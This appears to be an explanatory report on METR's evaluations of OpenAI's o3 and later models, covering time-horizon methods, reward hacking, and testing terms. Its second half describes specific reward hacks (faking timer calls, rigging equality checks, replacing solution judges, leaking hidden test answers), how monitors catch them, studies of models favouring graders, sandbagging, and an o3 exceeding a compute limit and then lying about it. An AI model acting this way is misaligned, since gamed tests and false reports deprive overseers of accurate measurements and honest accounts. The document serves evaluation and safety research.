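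The difference in token limits, apparently 16 million for the OpenAI models and 2 million for Claude, is harder to dismiss. METR's employee doubted that the lower limit had held Claude back. Another reason to doubt it is that a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before each command, so eight times as many tokens allow far fewer than eight times as many commands.

Still, METR recorded nearly four times as much working time for o3 as for Claude. Some of the difference may be due to slower responses from OpenAI's servers, and some to o3 continuing to work when Claude did not or could not.

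METR could settle this by cutting off every o3 run at 2 million tokens, counting unfinished runs as failures and recalculating the horizon. It did a similar analysis of the DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. It had given DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models 8 million tokens and the other models 2 million. It concluded that only one of the six models, Qwen2.5-72B, would have benefited substantially from more tokens.

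Differences between scaffolds probably matter less here than they did for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's data file gives each agent a code name, and the names for o3, o4-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all versions of "flock". So are the names for the DeepSeek models, which METR says it ran on triframe with slight modifications. So METR seems to have used much the same scaffold for all of them.

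The scaffold was a fairly simple, general-purpose program. Using similar scaffolds for o3 and Claude makes the comparison between them fairer, but it does not show how close either model came to its best possible performance. METR now also considers commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, when it chooses a scaffold.

### Good on HCAST, poor on RE-Bench

o3 had the longest horizon METR had published, but it did poorly on RE-Bench, the small set of AI research problems. One reader thought that o3's average on METR's RE-Bench chart was the lowest of the models shown, about level with o1-preview. The same reader noticed that o4-mini did well but owed its lead to a single problem, the one about making a calculation run faster on a graphics processor. The reader wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar problems.

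The simplest explanation is chance. The chart covered only five RE-Bench problems, while the time horizon came from a suite of nearly 200 tasks. With five problems, one unusually good or bad result moves the average a lot, as it did for o4-mini.

METR staff also rejected the idea that the models could not handle long tasks. According to one of them, o3 and o4-mini solved some tasks longer than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored almost zero. A few of these were more than four hours long, and no model METR had previously tested had done well on them. The staff member guessed that OpenAI's training tasks resembled HCAST more than RE-Bench, but said there were other possibilities.

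Another commenter suggested that o3 lost points because it often tried to cheat, since METR scored hacked runs as zero.

If the guess about training is right, o3's horizon overstates its general ability. Most HCAST tasks have a definite goal that a program can check, which also makes such tasks convenient for reinforcement learning. RE-Bench problems have no set endpoint, so the agent has to keep running experiments, judge which direction is promising and decide when to stop. A model could improve a great deal at reaching definite goals while improving much less at this kind of open-ended work.

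o3's poor RE-Bench result is compatible with a 92-minute horizon. All the RE-Bench problems count as eight-hour tasks, and o3's curve already implies that it would fail about four in five tasks of that length. The curve does not explain why models with shorter horizons did better.

Later results show that a few research problems can greatly affect a strong model's horizon. In its March 2026 note, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the tasks it had made public, which include all five RE-Bench problems in the current suite. METR traced nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks to RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks.

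o3 had the opposite imbalance, which a single average concealed. It was unimpressive on RE-Bench, the benchmark most directly related to METR's worry about AI speeding up AI research. The rise in the time horizon from o1 to o3 is therefore weak evidence that o3 had become much more useful for AI research.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 tasks. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute.

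METR's revision raised its estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 121 (95% interval 74 to 201). The 94 comes from a slightly different calculation than the 92 in the June 2025 data. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes. METR left some models out of its revision because they were no longer publicly available, so it presumably tested the released o3 rather than the checkpoint from April 2025.

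METR ran some models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software to separate the effects of the two changes. The figures are 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Tasks | Software | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vivaria | 94 (49–171) | 56 (29–94) |
| Original | Inspect | 78 (39–150) | 59 (27–114) |
| Revised | Vivaria | 116 (72–192) | 56 (32–90) |
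| Revised | Inspect | 119 (73–201) | 57 (30–101) |

On the original tasks, o3 did worse with the new software, Inspect, which shortened its estimated time horizon by about a sixth. METR compared o3's scores task by task and found the difference statistically significant, even though the confidence intervals overlapped. It concluded that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts, although the move to Inspect was not intended as a change in elicitation. On the revised tasks, the software made almost no difference.

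The revised tasks lengthened o3's horizon with either software and left Claude's almost unchanged. METR did not say why o3 gained more. Some of the tasks it fixed or removed had been easy to hack, and o3 may have lost more points on those than Claude did.

o3's estimated lead over Claude therefore varied from 1.3 times to 2.1 times across the four combinations. o3 was ahead in all of them, which supports the ranking. But the errors in the two models' horizons do not always move together, and the size of the lead depended on choices that had nothing to do with either model.

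The revised figure of 121 minutes predates METR's March correction of the slope mistake. According to METR, the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Every horizon depends on the uncertain times METR assigned to its tasks. METR's March 2026 note estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces this error. METR found that the noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, including o3, but made the 80% horizons of models in general too short.

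A deeper problem is that a task can take people longer without being harder for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 revised tasks. They dropped the assumption in METR's formula that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Instead, they used all the models' results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and fitted a curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve could bend but not go down.

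They found that difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed, and a five-hour task was much more difficult than a 30-minute one.

One possible reason is that short tasks include overhead that takes people time but probably doesn't make the tasks much harder for a model. When Kwa and colleagues at METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

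Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by fitting the curves without some task families and predicting the results on those families. Their two statistical models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried than the improved version of METR's approach, which uses one slope for all AI models. The largest changes were for older AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new and old curves were nearly the same for the most capable models.

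o3's 50% horizon lies well above the flat stretch, so this criticism leaves it mostly intact. Its 80% horizon of 20 minutes lies inside it. Where the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way, so that figure is much less secure. The slope in the eight-hour example inherits the problem, because it comes from the 80% horizon. The step from o1's 39 minutes to o3's 92, by contrast, is above the flat stretch and probably reflects a greater improvement than a step of the same ratio from, say, 5 minutes to 12.

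Repeated runs also contain less information than they seem to. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were either all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curves were correct. Running o3 another eight times on each task would therefore have narrowed its interval very little. Narrowing it much would have taken more tasks, especially long ones.

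Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks and reporting it as a length of time. If so, o3's position relative to other models is better supported than the claim that it could do half of all 92-minute tasks.

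## Reward hacking by o3 during the tests

o3's scores are only as good as METR's ability to notice when the model cheated. METR caught it tampering with its tests repeatedly. This behavior is known as reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the test setup instead of doing the task as intended. The name comes from training, where a high score earns a reward. o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so METR took the cheating as a sign of habits the model had picked up earlier.

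OpenAI reported in the system card that METR had detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. The card's one detailed example is the RE-Bench problem of making a calculation run faster on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring. One method was to replace the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny runtime, however slow the code was.

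METR published a fuller account, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, on June 5, 2025, seven weeks after o3's release. It gives reward-hacking rates for an earlier version of o3 and examples from the released version, on which METR saw similar results.

### Borrowed answers and rigged comparisons

In one example, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor, and the scoring program compared the code's output with a correct answer computed beforehand. o3's code searched back through the running program, found that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the program wait for the graphics processor to finish. Because the processor works in the background, the timer then stopped almost at once, and the code appeared to be both correct and nearly instantaneous.

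In another hack, o3 changed how equality worked for the object it returned, so that the scoring program would treat any answer as equal to the correct one. In a third case, o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. It replaced the function that judges solutions with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program for each problem.

These hacks took some skill, because o3 had to work out how the scoring program ran and which part of it could be changed from inside. But o3 made no effort to hide them, and its notes and code comments described the shortcuts quite accurately. METR considered the behavior relatively benign for this reason, and because the resulting programs usually failed in ways that anyone who tried them would notice.

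METR paid people more for better scores on the same tasks, but it knew of only one human attempt that resembled the models' hacks. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. METR acknowledged that people without those options might have behaved more like the models.

### From 0.7% to every run

On HCAST, the main set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually hacked in every run. Across RE-Bench, hacking was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST, which works out to at least 30% of runs.

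METR suggested several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it. The RE-Bench problems are also harder, so honest attempts are less likely to succeed. The scaffolds differed too. METR did not test these explanations separately.

Because these rates are so far apart, a pooled rate depends as much on the tester's choice of tasks as on the model. Suppose o3 hacks 0.7% of HCAST runs and 30% of RE-Bench runs. With no change in o3's behavior, the pooled rate would be 1.0% if RE-Bench made up 1% of all runs, 2.2% if it made up 5%, and 3.6% if it made up 10%.

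OpenAI's "roughly 1%" is hard to reconcile with METR's later rates. Those rates average more than 4% across all runs if we guess that METR ran five RE-Bench problems 24 times each, as it did the kernel problem, and about 100 HCAST tasks eight times each. OpenAI's total may include other runs, such as those on the very short tasks, where there is little to hack. METR may also have found fewer of the hacks by April. Its June figures include failed attempts, many of which it found only by reading runs with unremarkable scores, while OpenAI's 5 of 24 covers successful tampering.

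The kernel figure is also imprecise. Five hacks in 24 runs is 21%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 42%. The same model could easily have produced two hacks or nine in another 24 runs. The HCAST rate of 0.7% represents only five or six hacks in about 800 runs, so a couple of missed cases would change it noticeably.

Comparing models is difficult for the same reason. *EvilGenie* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, reports that METR later found 18 hacks in 789 GPT-5 runs across RE-Bench and HCAST, or 2.3%. This is more than twice OpenAI's figure for o3, but it does not show that GPT-5 cheats more, because the mix of tasks and the thoroughness of the search may both have changed. In June 2025, METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured this.

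*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluations, advises against combining METR's counts with other reward-hacking rates or inferring from them that larger models hack more. It recommends that evaluators report how many independent runs they did, whether the model could see the scoring code, how they decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behavior persists once they close the loophole. METR's post covers the first three at least in part, but not the fourth, which would have helped most with the disagreement about o3's motives.

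o3's tendency to hack is not confined to METR's tasks. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded an exploit rate of 11.8% for o3, compared with 7.1% for the smaller o3-mini. The rates ranged from zero, for two of Anthropic's models, to 13.9%, so o3 was near the top.

### How METR found the hacks

METR used a different method to look for reward hacking in each set of tasks. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and inspected those runs by hand. It found hacking on three kinds of task, then read every o3 run on them. METR found far more cases this way than from the scores alone, because many hacks failed and so didn't produce a suspicious score.

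High scores can't be used to detect cheating on HCAST, because an honest success and a perfect hack receive the same score. METR therefore had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts, identify any steps that involved cheating, and estimate how likely the cheating was to be intentional. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs its staff should review.

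Because hacking is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones. According to *EvilGenie*, the monitor METR used for GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. Among 789 runs, 18 of them hacks, those rates would produce about 35 false alarms and 15 correct ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged runs would be real hacks, even though the monitor would classify about 95% of all runs correctly.

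METR compared the monitor and the score check by applying both to a set of RE-Bench runs by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. Because each method missed some hacks, METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

The total number of hacks can be estimated from the overlap between the two detection methods, as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The monitor found four hacks and the score check found three, with two in common, which suggests a total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. This assumes that a hack missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. In practice, both methods probably tend to miss failed or subtle hacks, so the true number could be higher.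 For o3's RE-Bench runs, METR reduced the problem by reading every run on the three kinds of task where it had found hacking. For HCAST, it had only the monitor, which it described as crude and had barely tried to improve.

In a pilot with OpenAI, METR also compared o3's behavior with its reasoning. METR wrote instructions for a classifier to look for plans to hack in the chain of thought, and OpenAI ran the classifier on part of a set of 2,752 past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking and that it closely resembled what o3 had written openly in those cases.

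This is good evidence that the classifier's most confident reports were right, but weak evidence of how much hacking it missed. Even if none of the 10 random cases contained hacking, as many as a quarter of the unflagged queries could still have contained it.

Human review is also limited because it is sometimes unclear what counts as a hack. On the programming-contest task, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR still counted these runs as hacks, reasoning that the model might have learned the habit by hacking in training. It excluded from its counts another problem, which forbids most of the usual programming operations. Models often used the forbidden operations, but METR couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it.

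### Why a hack scores zero

According to OpenAI, METR scored successful hacks as zero when it calculated o3's results. But METR wrote in its post that it checked for successful hacks and excluded them from its reported results. Excluding a run, unlike scoring it as zero, does not count against the model. METR later described its standard method as marking cheating as failure, which agrees with OpenAI's account.

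Scoring the hack as zero makes sense if the purpose is to find out what the model can do. The kernel task is meant to measure skill at AI research engineering. Rewriting the timer doesn't show that skill, so counting it as a success would credit o3 with an improvement it didn't make.

But a zero may still underestimate the model. o3 might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. On the problem where it eventually hacked in every run, it may have made real progress first, which a zero does not count. A zero also leaves out o3's ability to find and alter the code that is supposed to check its work, which would matter to someone worried about an AI system breaking out of a restricted environment.

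Neither OpenAI's summary nor METR's June post gives o3's time horizon with the hacks counted as successes. Counting the HCAST hacks would probably have changed it very little. They occurred in 0.7% of HCAST runs, so they would have raised o3's average score by at most 0.7 percentage points. o3's average was about 5 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and its horizon was 70% longer, so in rough proportion, 0.7 points would add about 8%, or seven minutes. The RE-Bench hacks would add more because they were much more frequent and were all on tasks that METR counts as eight hours long. But RE-Bench is a small part of the suite, each run can count as no more than one success, and many of the hacks failed.

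The effect on RE-Bench's own average could be far greater. The horizon depends only on passes and fails, but this average uses the scores themselves, which can exceed 1. Fake runtimes close to zero could therefore inflate o3's average enough to make a disappointing result look outstanding. When the hacks are scored as zero, a low average could reflect either a preference for cheating or a lack of research skill.

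### Confused, misled or after the score

Older game-playing AI systems exploited loopholes without any notion of what their designers wanted. METR argues that o3 is different because it can describe the behavior its users want and recognize that a hack doesn't match it. After o3 produced one of its hacking plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time.

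The answers show that o3 could tell a hack from what the user wanted when someone drew its attention to the difference, but not that it had considered the user's wishes when it made the plan. The results also varied by task, and on some tasks o3 reliably said that its hack was what the user wanted. When it searched for contest answers that did not exist, it was plainly confused about its situation, though not necessarily about the rules. METR's count probably includes both deliberate shortcuts and mistakes.

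o3 may also have understood the tasks as games in which using loopholes is allowed. METR raised this possibility, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where the model is supposed to break into systems. If this were the whole explanation, clearer instructions should have stopped the hacking.

METR tested four additions to the prompt for a problem called Optimize LLM Foundry, running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledged that this scenario was contrived and that o3 might have seen through it. All of these tests used one problem, which seems to have been unusually tempting.

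A software engineer later repeated the experiment as a one-week project for an AI safety course. The task was to make a training program run faster while still producing almost the same trained model. The obvious shortcut is to copy the reference model and skip the training. The engineer used a language model to judge o3's 10 runs, and it classified all of them as taking a shortcut. o3 kept hacking after the engineer told it that it was not allowed to just copy the reference model.

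Hacking did become less common when the prompt instead warned that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification. Only 3 of 10 runs contained a hack, and in the other 7, o3 tried plausible ways of making the training faster. The drop from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples.

This result is some evidence against the idea that o3 just misread the task. The sentence about copying clarified the rules but had no effect, while the warning changed the consequences of cheating and had a large effect. A model trying to maximize its score would behave this way. But the warning may also have convinced o3 that the rule was serious, as it might convince a person who had assumed the contest allowed tricks. When the engineer rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague, the hacking returned.

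Training may explain why a model would pursue scores, because reinforcement learning also strengthens successful cheating that the developer fails to notice. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks. Explicit instructions not to exploit the environment reduced the behavior substantially but did not eliminate it.

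These pairs did not include o3, but OpenAI has since studied o3 directly, using versions saved during the part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about grading and oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. The model did more of this as training went on, in tests of both its abilities and its alignment. It also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase in that test.

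Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks over this period. So o3 may have learned to think about graders without being rewarded for many hacks, perhaps because working out what a grader rewards also helps in solving tasks honestly. Alternatively, rewarded hacks may have gone unnoticed or happened in another part of training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish obeying a grader from only thinking about it. They further trained two copies of each o3 version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the user preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. A model that sides with the user should write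 in the style its documents attribute to the user, while one that sides with the grader should write in the style attributed to the grader.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, even against the stated wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the preferences stayed small. In two further tests, the later version's willingness to break a promise or falsify a report varied much more with what it believed the grader rewarded than the earlier version's did. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on two open models that another organization had trained to hack. After that training, one model preferred the grader much more strongly than before, and the other changed less.

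*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an even simpler test, in which the prompt contains an instruction about what number to write and a hint that a different kind of number will score higher. o3 followed the hint more often as training progressed. It ignored the hint when the number had an undesirable label, such as "cost", so it was not just copying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In one case, its reasoning dismissed the threat of review as a bluff.

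The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late training version, so the safety training evidently had some effect. In the discussion of the experiment, one commenter thought the training had probably reduced the behavior mostly for the right reasons. The reply was that the released o3 still hacks, and that it behaves better partly because it recognizes when it is in an alignment test.

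They also disagreed about why the model hacked. The commenter thought the hacking suggested a fairly shallow motive, since a model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to give itself away over a toy problem. The other side replied that the model might expect no serious consequences from being caught, and that its reasoning was too convoluted to settle the question.

This work makes simple confusion a poor explanation for o3's more blatant hacks. The pursuit of a high score fits them better, and it also fits the model's response to the threat of disqualification. The evidence from early versions is indirect, however, because they had no safety training and the tasks mostly involved coding style, odd numbers and invented scenarios rather than rewriting a timer. None of this work establishes that o3 had any aim beyond scoring well.

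o3's motive matters for METR's measurements mainly because it affects the remedy. Better instructions would have produced honest runs and a more accurate score if o3 had misunderstood the tasks, but if it was trying to get a high score, METR would have had to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR also warned developers against simply punishing every hack a monitor catches, since the model might learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using detected hacks to fix the scoring instead.

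### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

Reward hacking was a nuisance in the o3 evaluation, but by June 2026 it had made METR's main measurement nearly unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 228 revised tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on its simple agent loop. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

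METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three use the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It has too few long tasks to make reliable estimates anywhere near 270 hours.

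An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats in six, and of the other 14, it succeeds in six and fails in eight. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, leaving them out gives 43%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. Under the first two rules, the 50% horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours, and under the third it is longer. In that third case, there are few longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve, so it can extend far beyond the data.

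Each rule depends on a guess about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, while counting it as success assumes either that the model would have succeeded or that cheating is as good as doing the work. Excluding the runs assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could have done as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding them removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

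The standard rule is the best of the three for a lower bound, provided that METR catches the cheating. It can't give an upper bound, because the model may have been able to do the work in some of the runs that METR marked as failures. The choice of rule also affects how the model ranks against others. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos. The other two estimates would rank it very differently. Since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also influence how often a model cheats, a small change in the instructions could change the measured horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

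METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well have been right, but it now relied little on METR's own test and partly on evidence from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

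METR drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. Because OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, METR thought the company would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

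## Testing time, access and hidden reasoning, compared with GPT-5

METR could catch o3 cheating because the evidence was in o3's code. A model that hid its abilities would leave much less evidence. Whether METR could have detected this depended on terms that OpenAI set: how long METR had, which version of the model it received, whether it could read the model's reasoning, and what OpenAI told it about the training. OpenAI gave METR better terms on most of these points for GPT-5, in August 2025, than it had for o1 or o3.

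Most entries in the table below come from OpenAI's system cards. "Not in card" means only that the card does not give the information. METR's own reports may include it. Some of the dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which takes them from a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked.

| Model | Time | Version tested | Sight of chain of thought | Information about the model | Review of METR's report by OpenAI |
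|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 days, plus 8 with an early version | Early version, then o1-preview | Not in card | Not in card | Not in card |
| o1 | Not in card | Earlier checkpoint | Not in card | Nothing on tool formats or other relevant training details | Not in card |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Does not apply (not a reasoning model) | Some internal test results, with context | Not in card |
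| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) | Earlier checkpoints | Apparently none before release | Some internal test results, with context | Not in card |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | At least one checkpoint; card does not say if final | Yes, in some tests | All the key background METR asked for | Yes |

### Fifteen days or three weeks

METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" using only simple scaffolds, as TechCrunch reported. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

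OpenAI said the work took 15 days, while METR said three weeks, according to miclchen. Both may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Or OpenAI may have counted only the days of access, while METR also counted the time it needed to finish its analysis. OpenAI does not explain in its card how it counted the days or respond to the complaint about time.

The testing time was not short compared with METR's other evaluations. OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, and METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 gives exact dates for o1-preview. METR received an early version on August 26, the smaller o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview itself on September 3, and it stopped testing on September 9. OpenAI released the models three days later, which would have left little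 time to act on an alarming result. For the full o1, OpenAI says only that outside testers had access to various versions from October to early December 2024, without giving dates for METR.

However, METR had little time for the work it had set itself. Adapting an agent to o1 had taken two to three engineer-weeks, and that is only part of what METR's guidelines ask for. In spring 2025, METR had at most three weeks for both o3 and o4-mini, and because o3 cheated, it also had to find and check the hacks.

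The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published a few months later in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI's 15 days were three quarters of that if they were business days, or about half if they were calendar days, which would have included 10 or 11 business days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on August 7. It shared preliminary results with OpenAI on August 1, the 17th weekday of that period.

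Evaluators also learn less from a day of access when the model responds slowly. METR gave o1-preview seven AI research tasks and saw non-trivial progress on two. OpenAI reported that this was somewhat worse than the best public model's result, but that problems with connection speed made the comparison imprecise. On tasks with a time limit, a slow server leaves the agent less time to work, and the evaluator can't easily tell how much better the agent would have done otherwise.

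Outside testers have not had steadily more time since then. In miclchen's list, GPT-5 has the longest documented access period among recent models. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

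### Earlier checkpoints and released models

Developers often keep training a model while outside evaluators test it. Starting early gives evaluators more time, but they test an earlier version than the final product. If they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days to test it.

OpenAI's own hacking tests of o1-preview give some idea of how much a model can change in the last weeks or days of development. In these tests, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, a near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. Neither version solved any college-level challenges, and they solved 2.5% and 7.3% of the professional-level ones, respectively. OpenAI concluded that even the final version fell short of its threshold for medium risk,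 but a model closer to the threshold could have crossed it in that time.

Mowshowitz pointed out that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview in the o1 system card, apparently because OpenAI had not run the tests on the o1 it released. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed this for some benchmarks, and said that the earlier checkpoint did not follow instructions as well and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". That reassured customers but made the safety problem worse. Mowshowitz objected that the card was supposed to check whether the released model was dangerous, and that OpenAI had put that model's name on results from a substantially weaker one. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

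Mowshowitz assumed that METR, at least, had tested the final o1, because its results were so strong. A METR staff member replied that it had not. METR had received an earlier checkpoint, as the card said, and had not tested o1 pro, the stronger version OpenAI also offered.

If METR's checkpoint had the weakness Roon described, the released o1 was probably a better agent than the one METR measured. An agent that follows instructions poorly tends to misuse its tools, so some of the failures METR classed as spurious might have disappeared in the released model without further work on the scaffold.

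OpenAI said in general terms that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, but this doesn't establish which versions METR had. METR may have received the launch candidates too late to use them, or the statement may describe other assessors, such as the US and UK institutes. The difference between versions probably mattered little here, because METR saw similar reward hacking in the released o3, and its later retests, presumably of the released version, gave broadly similar time horizons.

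METR's log of a later evaluation shows what a changing model does to a short schedule. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5:

- **November 4:** METR receives an early checkpoint.
- **November 7:** METR receives another checkpoint.
- **November 11:** OpenAI tells METR that the November 7 checkpoint is the final one.
- **November 12:** OpenAI tells METR that a bug may have affected this checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
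- **November 14:** METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR describes the evaluation as two weeks of work, but it collected the main results after November 12. The earlier days were useful for reading failed runs, trying scaffolds and asking OpenAI questions. But a figure such as "two weeks of access" can overstate the evaluator's time with the model it was supposed to judge, which was only a few days.

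### Why hidden reasoning matters

METR noticed no signs of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs. But according to OpenAI's summary, sandbagging might not be detectable in outputs, and detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

Sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, is harder to detect than the cheating METR caught. To tamper with a timer, a model has to write code that a person can find. Sandbagging can take the form of an ordinary mistake, such as leaving out a special case or giving up early. Models make such mistakes all the time, so the transcript alone may contain nothing suspicious.

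Sandbagging that lowers the average score by only a few points could also lower the time horizon a great deal. Suppose o3, which averaged about 65%, could have scored 70%. To score 65%, it would have had to fail on purpose in only one of every 14 runs that it could have passed. An evaluator who read a few dozen failures and found them plausible would have no reason to suspect sandbagging.

In separate tests, Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged evaluations or sabotaged tasks when this served their goals and they could plausibly deny it. In one scenario, a model had 100 units of computing credit for an urgent job and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had given the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it,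 so these results show that the models can behave this way and sometimes do under pressure. They are weak evidence of how o3 behaved in METR's tests, where nobody gave it a reason to underperform.

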